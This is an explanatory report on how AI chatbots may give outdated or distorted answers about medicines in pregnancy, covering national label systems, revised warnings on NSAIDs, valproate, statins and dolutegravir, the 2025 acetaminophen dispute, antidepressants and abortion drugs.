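A contraindication is the FDA's strongest warning, reserved for drugs whose risk outweighs any possible benefit (Healio, *FDA requests removal of strongest warning against statin use among pregnant women*, 2021). Because benefit is part of the definition, the same drug can be contraindicated for one illness and allowed for another, even though a given dose poses the same risk to the fetus. *Assessment of Potential Exposure to Pregnancy-Contraindicated Medications Among Women of Reproductive Age* (Ura and Matsuoka, 2026) gives two examples from Japan. In pregnancy, valproate is contraindicated for migraine but not for epilepsy, and zonisamide is contraindicated for parkinsonism but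 not for epilepsy.

"Not recommended" usually means most pregnant women should avoid or stop the drug, but some may have good reason to take it. "Insufficient data" means nobody can yet estimate the risk. A chatbot raises a false alarm if it treats missing data as a contraindication, and gives false reassurance if it treats them as evidence of safety.

A drug is "compatible" with pregnancy if there is enough human experience to expect little or no added risk at normal doses. The baseline risk remains, and the label may apply to only part of the pregnancy.

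### The same drug in different countries

*Discrepancies in the Evidence and Recommendation Levels of Pregnancy Information* (Noh, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) compared the labels of 81 drugs that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea had all approved between 2008 and 2016. The US labels contraindicated 8 of the drugs in pregnancy, compared with 41 in the United Kingdom, 41 in Japan and 34 in South Korea. The regulators probably had much the same evidence, so most of the gap must come from how they judge it and what they do when it is missing.

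Australia still uses letter categories, which are easily confused with the old US ones. The *Australian categorisation system for prescribing medicines in pregnancy*, from the country's medicines regulator, the TGA, defines category C as drugs that have harmed or may harm the fetus or newborn through their pharmacological effects, without causing malformations. Drugs with little human evidence go into category B, which is divided into three groups based on animal findings. A drug that was in category C in the United States because nobody had studied it would therefore probably be in category B in Australia, so an answer that cites "category C" is ambiguous unless it names the country.

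The TGA warns that a category B drug is not necessarily safer than a category C drug, and that category D drugs are not absolutely contraindicated. Clinicians seem to read the letters as a ranking anyway, which is the main complaint in *Classifying drugs in pregnancy*, an Australian article. The TGA also acknowledges that companies may, for legal reasons, choose a stricter category than the data justify.

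South Korea has a list of drugs contraindicated in pregnancy, divided into two grades. Lee, in *If Pregnant, Avoid Taking Acne and Depression Medications*, reports 1,078 drugs on the list. Grade 1 contains 131 drugs, including isotretinoin, that pregnant women must never take. The rest are in grade 2 and are generally prohibited, but a doctor may decide to prescribe them. A 2019 notice from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, *의약품 병용금기 성분 등의 지정에 관한 규정 일부개정고시*, added 96 ingredients to the list at once.

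Some entries in that notice show that a grade can be a poor guide to a drug's danger. Orlistat, a weight-loss drug that the gut hardly absorbs, is in grade 1, presumably because pregnant women don't need it. Dinoprostone is also in grade 1, except when doctors use it to induce labour from 38 weeks. Bupivacaine, a common anaesthetic for epidurals in labour, is in grade 2.

The same notice placed prednisone, a steroid for asthma, lupus and other inflammatory illnesses, in grade 2. Australia puts it in category A, for drugs that many pregnant women have taken without any proven increase in harm. A Korean doctor may still prescribe it, so the two systems are closer in practice than they look. But if a chatbot translates grade 2 as "contraindicated in pregnancy" and leaves out this exception, a woman with lupus may stop a drug that is protecting her and the pregnancy.

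Japanese labels contraindicate metformin, a diabetes drug, in pregnancy, whereas British guidelines recommend offering it to many women who develop diabetes while pregnant. Ura and Matsuoka note that Japanese labels often lag behind the clinical evidence.

A chatbot that repeats only the local label will therefore sometimes pass on an exaggerated warning. If it ignores the label, it will contradict the leaflet in the box and perhaps the woman's doctor, leaving her unsure whom to believe. It is better for the chatbot to give the evidence, mention that the local label is stricter and explain why.

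### When regulators tighten a warning

US labels for NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac, used to warn against taking them from about 30 weeks of pregnancy because of the danger to a blood vessel near the baby's heart. In October 2020 the FDA (2020) moved the start of the warning to about 20 weeks because NSAIDs can also cause rare but serious kidney problems in the fetus. Most of the amniotic fluid in the second half of pregnancy is fetal urine, so the fluid runs low when the kidneys work poorly. The Medical Letter (2020) reports that the new warning applies to both prescription and over-the-counter products.

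Suppose a woman at 24 weeks asks a chatbot about ibuprofen for back pain. An outdated answer would be that it is fine until the third trimester, which is now false reassurance in the United States. In Japan, however, the contraindication for NSAIDs typically still covers only late pregnancy, so a chatbot could give the same answer whether it relied on a Japanese source from 2026 or an American one from 2019.

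The newer warning can also cause false alarm. The kidney problems usually appear after days or weeks of treatment and often resolve when the woman stops, so a single tablet at 22 weeks is no reason to panic. Low-dose aspirin is also an NSAID, but the FDA exempted it because doctors prescribe it to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A chatbot that applies the 20-week rule to low-dose aspirin could persuade a woman not to take it.

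The European Union tightened its rules on valproate in 2018. Doctors there may no longer prescribe it in pregnancy for migraine or bipolar disorder, and may prescribe it for epilepsy only if no other treatment is suitable. A woman who could become pregnant can take it only under a prevention programme that includes pregnancy tests, effective contraception and a yearly specialist review. An answer based on older guidance might tell a pregnant woman with bipolar disorder that she can stay on valproate if her psychiatrist thinks it worthwhile, which is now false reassurance in Europe. An answer to a 25-year-old woman with epilepsy is also falsely reassuring if it covers the dose and side effects but not the prevention programme.

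In 2024 the European Medicines Agency added a precaution for men taking valproate because of a possible risk of developmental disorders in children whose fathers took it in the three months before conception. The evidence is much weaker than for mothers, but a chatbot that tells a couple that only the woman's medicines matter is giving advice that predates this precaution.

In 2023, the European agency also tightened its rules on topiramate, which treats epilepsy and prevents migraine. Doctors already knew that the drug could cause malformations and slow growth before birth. The agency then reviewed studies suggesting that children exposed to it in the womb have two to three times the risk of autism, intellectual disability or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, compared with children of women with epilepsy who took no epilepsy drug. It limited topiramate for epilepsy in pregnancy to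 women with no suitable alternative and required a prevention programme like the one for valproate. However, the French study that linked valproate to developmental disorders found no consistent link for topiramate. An outdated answer would give false reassurance if it recommended topiramate as a safe replacement for valproate or mentioned only the risk of a cleft lip.

In September 2025 the FDA also began to change the label for acetaminophen, on evidence that many specialists dispute.

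### When regulators relax a warning

The first statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, went on sale in the United States in 1987, and the whole class was in category X. In July 2021 the FDA (2021) asked companies to remove the contraindication in pregnancy. By then, observational studies had found no drug-related increase in major birth defects after researchers allowed for other risks such as diabetes, according to the National Lipid Association's *NLA Statement on FDA Drug Safety Communication Regarding Statins and Pregnancy* (2021). The data on miscarriage were still insufficient.

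The change moved statins from "contraindicated" to "not recommended for most", which is easy to misread as "compatible" with pregnancy. The FDA still advises most women to stop statins when they learn they are pregnant. Hardening of the arteries develops slowly, so a break during pregnancy should make little difference to the long-term result for most patients, according to the revised label wording that Sahin (2022) presented. But doctors may now consider a statin for pregnant women at very high risk, as the US Indian Health Service (2021) told its clinicians.

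An outdated answer is that "statins are category X and cause birth defects". The advice to stop is still right for a healthy woman of 30 with high cholesterol. But if she has been taking the drug for six weeks without knowing she was pregnant, the answer is a false alarm that may terrify her with a harm that studies have not found. It is also a false alarm for a woman who has had a heart attack, who might give up a treatment that her cardiologist would have continued. A chatbot that repeats only the headline of the 2021 change could make the opposite error and tell users that statins are now safe in pregnancy.

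The warning about dolutegravir, an HIV drug, lasted only a few years. In May 2018 researchers in Botswana reported neural tube defects in 4 of 426 babies (0.9%) whose mothers were taking it when they conceived, compared with 0.1% for other HIV drugs. Regulators and the World Health Organization quickly advised caution for women who might become pregnant. At the usual rate, 426 babies would have about half a case, and four or more would occur by chance in roughly one such group in 500. But researchers watch many drugs and many defects, which makes it more likely that a cluster like this will appear somewhere by chance.

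The warning was reasonable at the time, but by 2022 the same study had recorded 10 cases among 9,460 exposed babies, or 0.11%, the same rate as with other HIV drugs. In 2019, the WHO had already recommended dolutegravir for everyone, including pregnant women. A chatbot that still tells a woman with HIV to avoid it if she might conceive raises a false alarm. If she switches to a less effective drug or stops treatment, the virus may rebound and she may pass it to the baby.

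Concern about dolutegravir eased quickly because a large study was already recording births. Most drugs have no such study. Sahin took the history of statins as proof that pregnancy safety data take a long time to arrive. Winterfeld and colleagues add that companies and regulators quickly update labels with new findings of malformations but rarely add reassuring evidence, even when it is extensive. If they are right, an answer can match the current label and still be a false alarm, and a model that learns mainly from labels will pick up more unjustified warnings than unjustified reassurances.

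### Old letters in new text

A chatbot can learn the former US FDA letters from recent sources, because researchers and publishers still use them. In *Medication Use Patterns and Exposure to High-Risk Medications Among Pregnant Women*, Çeçen, Çetinkaya Demir and colleagues (2026) studied 469 pregnant women who consulted a Turkish teratology service between 2017 and 2025. They sorted the women's medicines by these letters and found that 57.3% of the women had taken at least one drug in category D or X, which they call "high-risk". But more than half of the category X exposures were to hormone preparations, many of them probably prescribed for gynaecological or fertility reasons. Çeçen and colleagues acknowledge that the letters oversimplify the risk and ignore dose and timing. They used the letters partly because the official product information for many medicines sold in Türkiye still includes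 them.

In their Eritrean study, Abdu and colleagues counted category C as well as D as potentially risky, so the most common "risky" medicine was omeprazole, a heartburn drug. MIMS's *Safety of Drugs in Pregnancy*, part of a widely used drug reference, also still prints the FDA definitions, with a note that the categories do not form a rising scale of risk. A model trained on enough text of this kind will learn to attach letters to drugs but may not learn the caveats.

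The FDA no longer updates its pregnancy letter categories, so the X for statins was not revised when the contraindication behind it was removed. Some newer drugs never had a letter because companies that applied for approval after 30 June 2015 had to use the narrative format from the start, according to the FDA's *Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Final Rule*. If a chatbot gives a US category for one of these drugs, it has either made the letter up or taken it from another country's system.

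An Australian letter, by contrast, may be current. The TGA added five treatments to its database on 24 December 2025, according to AJP's *TGA adds new entries to prescribing medicines in pregnancy database*. New grading schemes are also still appearing. In September 2025 the Zhejiang Health Service Industry Promotion Association in China published its own standard, *Risk category rule for medication during pregnancy*.

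## Acetaminophen: the studies and the official disagreement

Acetaminophen (paracetamol), sold in the United States as Tylenol, is the usual first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy. Prada, Ritz and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of pregnant women take it and about a fifth take it for more than 20 days (*Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, 2025). In September 2025 President Donald Trump told pregnant women not to take it. The FDA issued a much milder caution the same day, and the main US obstetric organisations continued to recommend the drug.

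### What Trump and the FDA said

At a press conference on 22 September 2025, Trump repeatedly said "Don't take Tylenol" and spoke of a "very increased" risk of autism, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label, relabel decades-old GSK drug*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tylenol maker defends product amid FDA scrutiny* reports that he also called its use in pregnancy "not good" and asked women to limit it unless medically necessary. Even his own remarks ranged from a flat prohibition to advice with an exception for medical need.

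In its press release that day, the FDA said that acetaminophen use in pregnancy "may be associated" with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It added that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies contradicted the association. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the choice "still belongs with parents" and that taking the drug remained reasonable in certain situations. In his letter to doctors, *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (2025), Makary asked them to "consider minimizing" acetaminophen for routine low-grade fevers. He also called it the safest over-the-counter option for pain and fever in pregnancy.

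A pregnant woman with a temperature of 39 °C could have heard the president say "don't take it", but the FDA's caution did not apply to her because the letter concerned low-grade fevers. The press release acknowledged that high fevers can endanger the child. A chatbot that tells her "the US government warns against Tylenol in pregnancy" merges the two messages into the president's stronger one.

### Where the label stands

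In September 2025 the FDA began the process of changing the acetaminophen label. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight* (2025) reported that Tylenol's manufacturer, Kenvue, might dispute the result. In October Kenvue asked the agency to reject an activist group's petition for an autism warning. It argued that the FDA had reviewed the evidence for over a decade, most recently that August, and had repeatedly found no support for a causal link. In June 2026 the label still had not changed, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*. Fortune (2025) noted that the label already advised pregnant women to ask a doctor before use.

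Some news outlets misreported the FDA's position, in both directions. Pharmaceutical Technology wrote that manufacturers must "from now on" warn of autism and ADHD. FOX 41 Yakima's headline, *FDA and Kenvue Say No Autism Link to Tylenol Use During Pregnancy*, implies that the FDA denied any link, but the statement about the agency's past reviews came from Kenvue. A chatbot that searches the web could find either page and report a warning that doesn't exist or an all-clear that the FDA never gave.

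### The case for an association

Prada and colleagues published their review in *BMC Environmental Health* in August 2025, about five weeks before the announcement. They found 46 observational studies of children's development after exposure to acetaminophen in the womb and scored each for bias and strength of evidence. According to their abstract, 27 studies found more problems in exposed children, 9 found no significant link and 4 found fewer problems. Their figures for each outcome add up to slightly different totals, with 25 studies finding more problems, 7 finding no significant link, 5 finding fewer problems and 9 finding mixed results. On either count, more than half of the studies found more problems in exposed children.

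The review did not pool the results because the studies had measured exposure and outcomes too differently. But counting studies can't show how large an effect is or reveal a mistake that most of them share. If women who often take acetaminophen are more likely to have children with ADHD for other reasons, 27 studies can all find the association even if the drug doesn't cause ADHD.

Prada and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses that estimated the size of the association. One found a relative risk of 1.34 for ADHD and 1.19 for autism. The other found odds ratios of 1.26 and 1.19. In both, longer use was associated with a higher risk. The CDC estimates that 1 in 31 American children have an autism diagnosis by age 8. Even if acetaminophen caused the whole 19% increase, diagnoses would rise from about 32 in 1,000 children to about 38. An effect of that size would matter greatly because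 so many women take the drug, but "very increased" overstates it.

The review also draws on laboratory evidence. Acetaminophen crosses the placenta, and in animals it increases oxidative stress in the fetal brain and interferes with hormones. These experiments avoid confounding, but the findings may not carry over to women taking ordinary doses. A weaker argument is that autism and ADHD diagnoses rose more than twentyfold as acetaminophen became the standard painkiller in pregnancy. Diagnosis changed greatly over the same decades, and Prada and colleagues warn that such trends cannot establish a cause.

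Andrea Baccarelli, the review's senior author and dean of the faculty at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, disclosed that he had been an expert witness for families suing over acetaminophen. That doesn't make the review wrong, but its conclusion depends on judgments about which studies to trust. For a large Swedish study, the reviewers rated the ordinary comparison at low risk of bias from confounding and the comparison between siblings at "probably high" risk. This ranking is unusual because researchers use sibling comparisons to reduce confounding. Prada and colleagues defend it by arguing that differences between one pregnancy and the next can distort a sibling comparison more than an ordinary one.

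### What happens when researchers compare siblings

Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues conducted that Swedish study, which Karolinska Institutet (2024) announced in April 2024. It covers 2.48 million children born between 1995 and 2019, about 186,000 of whom had recorded exposure to acetaminophen. By age 10, 1.53% of the exposed children and 1.33% of the others had an autism diagnosis, a gap of 0.20 percentage points. After adjustment for measured differences between the families, the gap was 0.09 points, or about one extra case per 1,000 children. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast diagnoses accumulate in the two groups, was 1.05 for autism and 1.07 for ADHD.

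The team then compared siblings whose exposure differed, and the remaining association disappeared. The hazard ratio was 0.98 for both autism (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04) and ADHD (0.94 to 1.02).

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) found the same pattern in Hong Kong health records from 2001 to 2023. In the ordinary comparison, autism and ADHD were more common among exposed children. Between siblings, the adjusted hazard ratio was 1.00 for autism (0.91 to 1.11) and 1.01 for ADHD (0.93 to 1.08).

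The Hong Kong team also looked at acetaminophen that mothers had taken before they became pregnant. Those doses could not have affected the fetus, yet they too were associated with autism and ADHD. The simplest explanation is that mothers who take acetaminophen differ from those who don't. This check is not conclusive, because a woman who took the drug before pregnancy may well have taken it during pregnancy too. Other studies have reached a different result with the same kind of check. Prada and colleagues cite one from the Nurses' Health Study II, a large American cohort, as evidence that use during pregnancy itself matters.

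Genes and other factors that siblings share probably explain much of the difference between the results of ordinary studies and those of sibling comparisons, as *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review of the controversy, concludes. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, also says that the mothers' reasons for taking the drug may explain some of the association.

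### The critics' reply

Prada and colleagues offer another explanation for the sibling results, which is that the Swedish records missed most of the women who took the drug. Midwives asked women about medicines in general, without naming acetaminophen, and the prescription register does not cover tablets bought over the counter. Only 7.5% of the children were recorded as exposed, while roughly 50% of pregnant women worldwide take the drug. Three other Swedish studies from the same period, which used biological samples and mothers' reports, found that between 56% and 63% of women took it. More than five in six users may therefore have been counted as non-users.

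As a rough calculation, suppose that half of all pregnant women took acetaminophen, that the records showed use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, and that the drug raised the risk of autism or ADHD by 20%. About 46% of the children recorded as unexposed would have been exposed, and the true relative risk of 1.20 would look like 1.10. That share could be higher among siblings, where such errors matter more. If it were 80%, the true 1.20 would look like 1.03, which is inside the Swedish confidence interval for autism and just outside the one for ADHD.

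The Swedish study therefore can't rule out a small effect, especially on autism. But the missing records matter less if the risk grows with the dose. Women whose use was recorded in a prescription register or a midwife's notes probably took more than average, so the study should still have detected much of any harm from heavy use.

Critics have a stronger point about women who take acetaminophen for weeks. Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues (2021), in *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, found an association between long-term use and ADHD in a Norwegian cohort. The association disappeared when they compared siblings, but only 34 sibling pairs differed in long-term exposure. An earlier study of the same cohort, with 134 such pairs and a broader set of developmental measures, found worse results in the exposed siblings. The reassuring evidence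 for long-term use is therefore much more limited than you would expect from the total of 2.48 million Swedish children.

The studies that found harm have also had trouble measuring exposure. According to *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD*, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM), the US body for specialists in high-risk pregnancy, used to dismiss such studies partly because they relied on mothers' own reports and did not record doses precisely. Researchers on the Boston Birth Cohort, which the FDA cited, avoided that problem by measuring the drug in umbilical cord blood. But the body clears acetaminophen within about a day, so their samples mostly reflect what women took around delivery.

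### The reviews of 2026

A 2026 review in *Developmental Medicine & Child Neurology* combined seven earlier meta-analyses covering more than 3 million participants. Across all the studies, the reviewers found small associations between acetaminophen use in pregnancy and autism and ADHD. When they looked only at the better studies, the associations approached zero, according to WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, notes that small associations remained in some analyses.

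Prada and colleagues had reported the reverse, that better studies were more likely to find an association. The two teams probably disagree mainly about how much to trust sibling comparisons. The 2026 review reanalyses existing studies, many of which Prada and colleagues had already considered, so it is a second judgment on much of the same data. The Hong Kong study is more valuable in that respect because it adds data from new families.

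The evidence as a whole makes it very unlikely that ordinary use has a large effect. The sibling results fit best with no effect, but a small one remains possible, particularly after weeks of use. Eke (2025) reached a similar view in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a physician's appraisal of the Prada review, calling the associations modest and inconsistent.

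### What the authorities advise

After the government's statements, the SMFM reviewed its 2017 guidance because of them and published a new version in June 2026. The society still recommends acetaminophen as the first-line medicine for pain and fever in pregnancy. It acknowledges that some studies have found associations with developmental problems, but considers their methods too weak to support a conclusion about cause. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) largely agrees. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced on 23 September 2025, the day after Trump's press conference, that its advice had not changed.

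| | On a causal link with autism | On use in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2025 | Acetaminophen is a likely contributor | "Don't take" it; elsewhere, limit it unless medically necessary |
| FDA, September 2025 | Possible association, cause not established | Consider minimising it for routine low-grade fevers |
| EMA, September 2025 | No link found in the available evidence | Use when needed, at the lowest effective dose and frequency |
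| ACOG | The evidence does not support one | First-line treatment, in consultation with a clinician |
| SMFM, June 2026 | The studies cannot establish one | First-line treatment, at the lowest effective dose for the shortest time |
| Prada and colleagues, August 2025 | Plausible but not proven | Lowest effective dose for the shortest time, under medical guidance |

Researchers who urge caution about acetaminophen and specialists who defend it give almost the same advice about dose, but they disagree about how prominently to mention autism and whether a mild fever is reason enough to take the drug. Prada and colleagues call in their abstract for "immediate steps" to advise women to limit acetaminophen, but in their conclusion they reject "a broad limitation" and recommend weighing risks and benefits for each woman. In 2021, a group of scientists and doctors had already asked the FDA to review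 its guidance, citing associations in 26 of 29 studies with 220,000 mother-child pairs.

### Fever and the lack of a better drug

Acetaminophen is hard to replace. The SMFM says untreated fever, particularly in the first trimester, raises the risk of miscarriage and preterm birth. Prada and colleagues also mention neural tube defects. It is less certain how much acetaminophen reduces these risks, because the infection causing the fever may do some of the harm itself. The autism and ADHD studies are also open to confounding by indication, because researchers often can't use medical records to separate the effect of a fever from that of the drug.

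The obvious substitutes for acetaminophen are worse. Ibuprofen and other NSAIDs carry a US warning from about 20 weeks of pregnancy, and the FDA repeated in its September 2025 press release that ibuprofen and aspirin have well-documented harmful effects on the fetus. Prada and colleagues, despite their concerns about acetaminophen, see no clear alternative drug and suggest physical cooling or medical advice for fever. Cooling may help with a mild fever, but it doesn't relieve a migraine or a toothache.

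### What happened to use after the announcement

A study in *The Lancet* in March 2026 found that emergency department orders of acetaminophen for pregnant patients fell by 10% in the months after Trump's statement. Orders for patients who were not pregnant did not change, so a general shift in hospital practice probably does not explain the drop.

The figure shows that a public warning quickly changed treatment, but not how much harm followed. Some patients may have had a mild complaint that needed no drug. Others may have gone without relief, endured a high fever or taken something riskier. Hospital orders also do not cover the tablets that women take, or decide not to take, at home. The effect could have been larger there, because no doctor is present and a chatbot may be the only adviser.

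### A correct answer today

A good answer to "Can I take Tylenol while pregnant?" starts by saying that acetaminophen remains the recommended first choice for pain and fever, at the lowest dose that works and for the shortest time needed. The chatbot can then explain that some studies have found slightly more autism and ADHD in exposed children, that the association mostly disappears when researchers compare siblings, and that a small effect remains possible. It should also mention that the FDA advised doctors in 2025 to consider minimising use for mild fevers, while ACOG, the SMFM and European regulators still recommend the drug when a woman needs it. A woman with a high or persistent fever should treat it and contact her doctor or midwife.

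A chatbot's answer should mention the official disagreement, because many users have heard about it and will wonder whether the answer takes it into account. But it shouldn't give the disagreement too much space. An answer with three paragraphs on autism and one line on fever could frighten a woman out of taking acetaminophen, even if every sentence is accurate.

"Tylenol causes autism, so avoid it" is a false alarm. So is "the FDA now requires an autism warning", at least going by the label's status in June 2026. These answers do the most harm to a woman who has a high fever at eight weeks, or who switches to ibuprofen at 30 weeks because she thinks it is safer. A woman who took two tablets last month can't undo that, and if a chatbot tells her only about a "possible link with autism", she may feel guilty for years about something that very probably did no harm.

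It is easy to understate the evidence when correcting an exaggerated claim. In Psychiatric Times' *Pregnancy & Tylenol*, a psychiatrist tells a conference that "there really is no evidence that Tylenol is associated with autism". Many studies have found an association, and the dispute is about what causes it. A chatbot that repeats her sentence overstates what researchers know about long-term use and loses credibility with any user who has seen one of those studies.

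False reassurance is more dangerous when the chatbot doesn't ask why the woman needs the drug. Suppose she is 30 weeks pregnant and has taken acetaminophen every day for two weeks for a new headache. "It's safe, keep taking it" leaves out the advice to limit the duration. Its most serious omission, which is unrelated to autism, is that a new, persistent headache in the second half of pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, so she needs someone to check her blood pressure that day.

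## Antidepressants, abortion medicines and vaccines: disputes of different kinds

The dispute over acetaminophen is mostly about evidence, and it would largely end if researchers agreed on what the drug does to a child's brain. Other disputes would continue even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two women can accept the same figures for an antidepressant and still disagree about whether protection from a relapse is worth the chance that the baby will be jittery in its first week. If doctors agreed on every medical fact about mifepristone, the main abortion drug in the United States, a court would still have to decide whether they may mail it to Louisiana.

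When people disagree about evidence, the correct answer is the best current estimate, with its uncertainty. Studies can't settle disagreements about how much different outcomes matter, so a chatbot can give the figures and describe the risks of each choice, but it should leave the weighing to the user. When the dispute is about what is allowed, the correct answer is the law in force in the user's state that day, under the relevant statute or court order, and this isn't evidence about whether the drug is safe.

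Most public disputes mix these questions, so a chatbot has to separate them before it can answer any of them properly.

### The FDA panel on antidepressants

SSRIs, such as sertraline and fluoxetine, are the most widely used antidepressants. Doctors prescribe them to 6–8% of pregnant women in the United States, according to Michigan Public (2025). On 21 July 2025 the FDA brought ten experts together to discuss these drugs. The FDA wrote in its invitation that such panels "may offer recommendations for regulatory action", according to the copy that the drug-safety website RxISK reproduced in *Unsafe Safety Systems* (2025).

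AAPP's *FDA Panel Casts Doubt on Safety of SSRI Use in Pregnancy* reports that most of the panelists thought antidepressants harm developing babies and that the FDA should warn women more strongly. Adam Urato, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, wanted a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. But RAPS's *FDA panel debates label change on SSRI use during pregnancy* describes disagreements over how well the drugs work and whether doctors should treat depression in pregnancy with medication, as they would high blood pressure. Whether to medicate depression is partly a question of values, because the answer depends on how much a mother's suffering counts.

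In August, 114 organisations, including the American Psychiatric Association (2025), sent a letter of protest. They pointed out that only one panelist was an expert in mental health around pregnancy and birth. They also said the panel had cited studies showing harm without mentioning their flaws, and had almost ignored what untreated illness does to the mother. A majority on this panel is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general think, though this doesn't prove the panelists wrong.

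The panel's critics sometimes overstate their case too. In a KFF Health News article, a nurse practitioner says that long-term studies of exposed children haven't found problems. Some have found associations, and researchers disagree about the cause. Critics also list preterm birth and pre-eclampsia among the risks of untreated depression. Those links also come from observational studies, which don't show that an antidepressant would remove the risk.

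Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, made a more careful challenge when it petitioned the FDA in November for stronger warnings and a long-term study of exposed children. The group said that neither the "Make America Healthy Again" movement nor many of the views at the July meeting had influenced it. In its proposed label text, it stresses that depression in pregnancy needs treatment and that women should not stop these drugs suddenly. It also says that women should use them only if the benefits outweigh the risks, but this is true of nearly every medicine and gives readers little guidance.

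The FDA heard from antidepressant petitioners at a private session in March 2026, for which AbuDagga prepared Public Citizen's slides, *FDA's Private, Virtual Listening Session With Antidepressant Petitioners* (2026). On 11 May, an FDA official wrote that the agency had not reached a decision (Bennett, 2026). A chatbot that reports a new FDA warning because of the July panel is therefore wrong, since the panel discussed the issue but did not rule on it.

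### Current estimates for the baby

The most common effect is newborn adaptation syndrome. After exposure in the third trimester, a baby may be jittery or irritable, feed badly or breathe too fast. Most cases are mild and pass within days, but some babies need help with breathing or feeding. Public Citizen says the syndrome affects "up to 30%" of exposed newborns, a figure from the upper end of study estimates, but in its proposed label text it makes the stronger claim of "about 30%". The current label describes the complications but doesn't give their frequency, so a chatbot that relies on it can't tell a woman how likely they are.

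Persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn is much rarer and more dangerous. The blood vessels in the baby's lungs stay narrow after birth, so too little oxygen reaches the body. The FDA warned of a possible link with SSRIs in 2006, after a study found about six times the usual risk, and in 2011 it described later findings as conflicting. In 2015 Krista Huybrechts and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on 3.8 million US pregnancies. The condition affected about 3.2 in 1,000 babies exposed to SSRIs late in pregnancy and 2.1 in 1,000 whose mothers took no antidepressant. When the team compared only women with depression and adjusted for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.29. A chatbot answer that gives a sixfold risk is therefore out of date, but one that says there is no risk overstates the evidence, because a small increase is still possible.

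The labels of some SSRIs say that decades of data have not established an increase in birth defects. Paroxetine's label, however, reports a less than twofold increase in heart malformations after first-trimester exposure and advises considering other treatments before starting the drug. About 1 baby in 100 has a heart defect, so this is at most one extra case per 100. An answer about SSRIs as a group can therefore be slightly too reassuring for a woman choosing a first antidepressant while trying to conceive.

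The evidence on neurodevelopment resembles that on acetaminophen. Elizabeth Suarez and colleagues (2022) studied US insurance records covering about 146,000 pregnancies with antidepressant exposure. Exposed children had up to twice the rate of some disorders, but the increase disappeared after the team adjusted for the mothers' illnesses and compared siblings. Public Citizen relies more on animal experiments and brain imaging, which suggest that the drugs might predispose children to anxiety or depression that appears only in later childhood or adolescence. It calls the human evidence uncertain. Talker News' *Pills or no pills?* (2026) reports a September study in which antidepressants could not fully explain a higher rate of special educational needs, wording that leaves room for a partial effect.

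Suppose a woman who is well on sertraline asks at 34 weeks whether she should stop to spare the baby withdrawal. A good answer would explain that up to 3 in 10 exposed babies have some symptoms, which are usually brief and which hospital staff can watch for. It would also explain that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal in her and may bring her depression back around the birth. The decision also depends on her history and what she fears most. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, says in Drug Topics' *FDA Panel Weighs Risks, Benefits of SSRI Use During Pregnancy* that women who continue treatment do so after counselling that covers their "needs, values, and priorities" as well as the data.

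### When "safe in pregnancy" has several meanings

For most drugs, a user who asks "is it safe in pregnancy?" means "will it harm the baby I want to have?", but a user asking about mifepristone, misoprostol or methotrexate may mean something else.

Mifepristone blocks progesterone, the hormone that maintains a pregnancy, and misoprostol makes the womb contract. Women take mifepristone and then misoprostol to end a pregnancy, which the FDA allows up to ten weeks. Doctors also use both drugs after a miscarriage when the tissue has not passed. In a trial of 300 women published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, one dose of misoprostol completed the miscarriage in 84% of those who had first taken mifepristone and 67% of those who had not. After such a miscarriage there is no living embryo or fetus to harm, so "safe" can only mean safe for the woman.

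Misoprostol also protects the stomach from ulcers caused by anti-inflammatory painkillers. A woman with arthritis who takes it for that reason and wants to stay pregnant risks losing the pregnancy. If the pregnancy continues, the baby has a higher risk of limb defects and a rare facial paralysis, though the absolute risk appears to be low.

Methotrexate stops fast-growing cells from dividing. Low weekly doses treat rheumatoid arthritis, but the drug is a potent teratogen, so women must stop taking it before they try to conceive. Doctors also use it to treat some ectopic pregnancies. These grow outside the womb, cannot survive and can cause fatal internal bleeding.

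If a chatbot tells a woman with a miscarriage that misoprostol is "contraindicated in pregnancy", it raises a false alarm that may delay her treatment. Telling a pregnant woman with arthritis that obstetricians use misoprostol routinely is accurate but falsely reassuring. The right answer depends on what the drug is for and whether the user hopes to continue the pregnancy.

### What critics dispute about mifepristone

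The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 and has repeatedly reaffirmed that it is safe and effective. In the US studies of the two-drug regimen listed on its label, 0.03% to 0.5% of women needed a blood transfusion, 0.04% to 0.6% were hospitalized, and 2.9% to 4.6% visited an emergency department. According to the patient leaflet, 2 to 7 women in 100 need a surgical procedure to complete the abortion or stop the bleeding.

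In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, published a very different figure, based on insurance claims for 865,727 mifepristone abortions. It reported a "serious adverse event" within 45 days in 10.93% of them. Much of the difference comes from what it counted. The total includes emergency visits related to the abortion, which the label also lists as serious adverse reactions. But it also includes further procedures to complete the abortion, and ectopic pregnancies, which mifepristone does not cause. Other researchers objected that the think tank had not released its data and that billing codes can be a poor guide to how serious a complication was. Adding the label's figures for emergency visits to the leaflet's figures for follow-up procedures gives between about 5% and 12%, though this counts women who had both twice.

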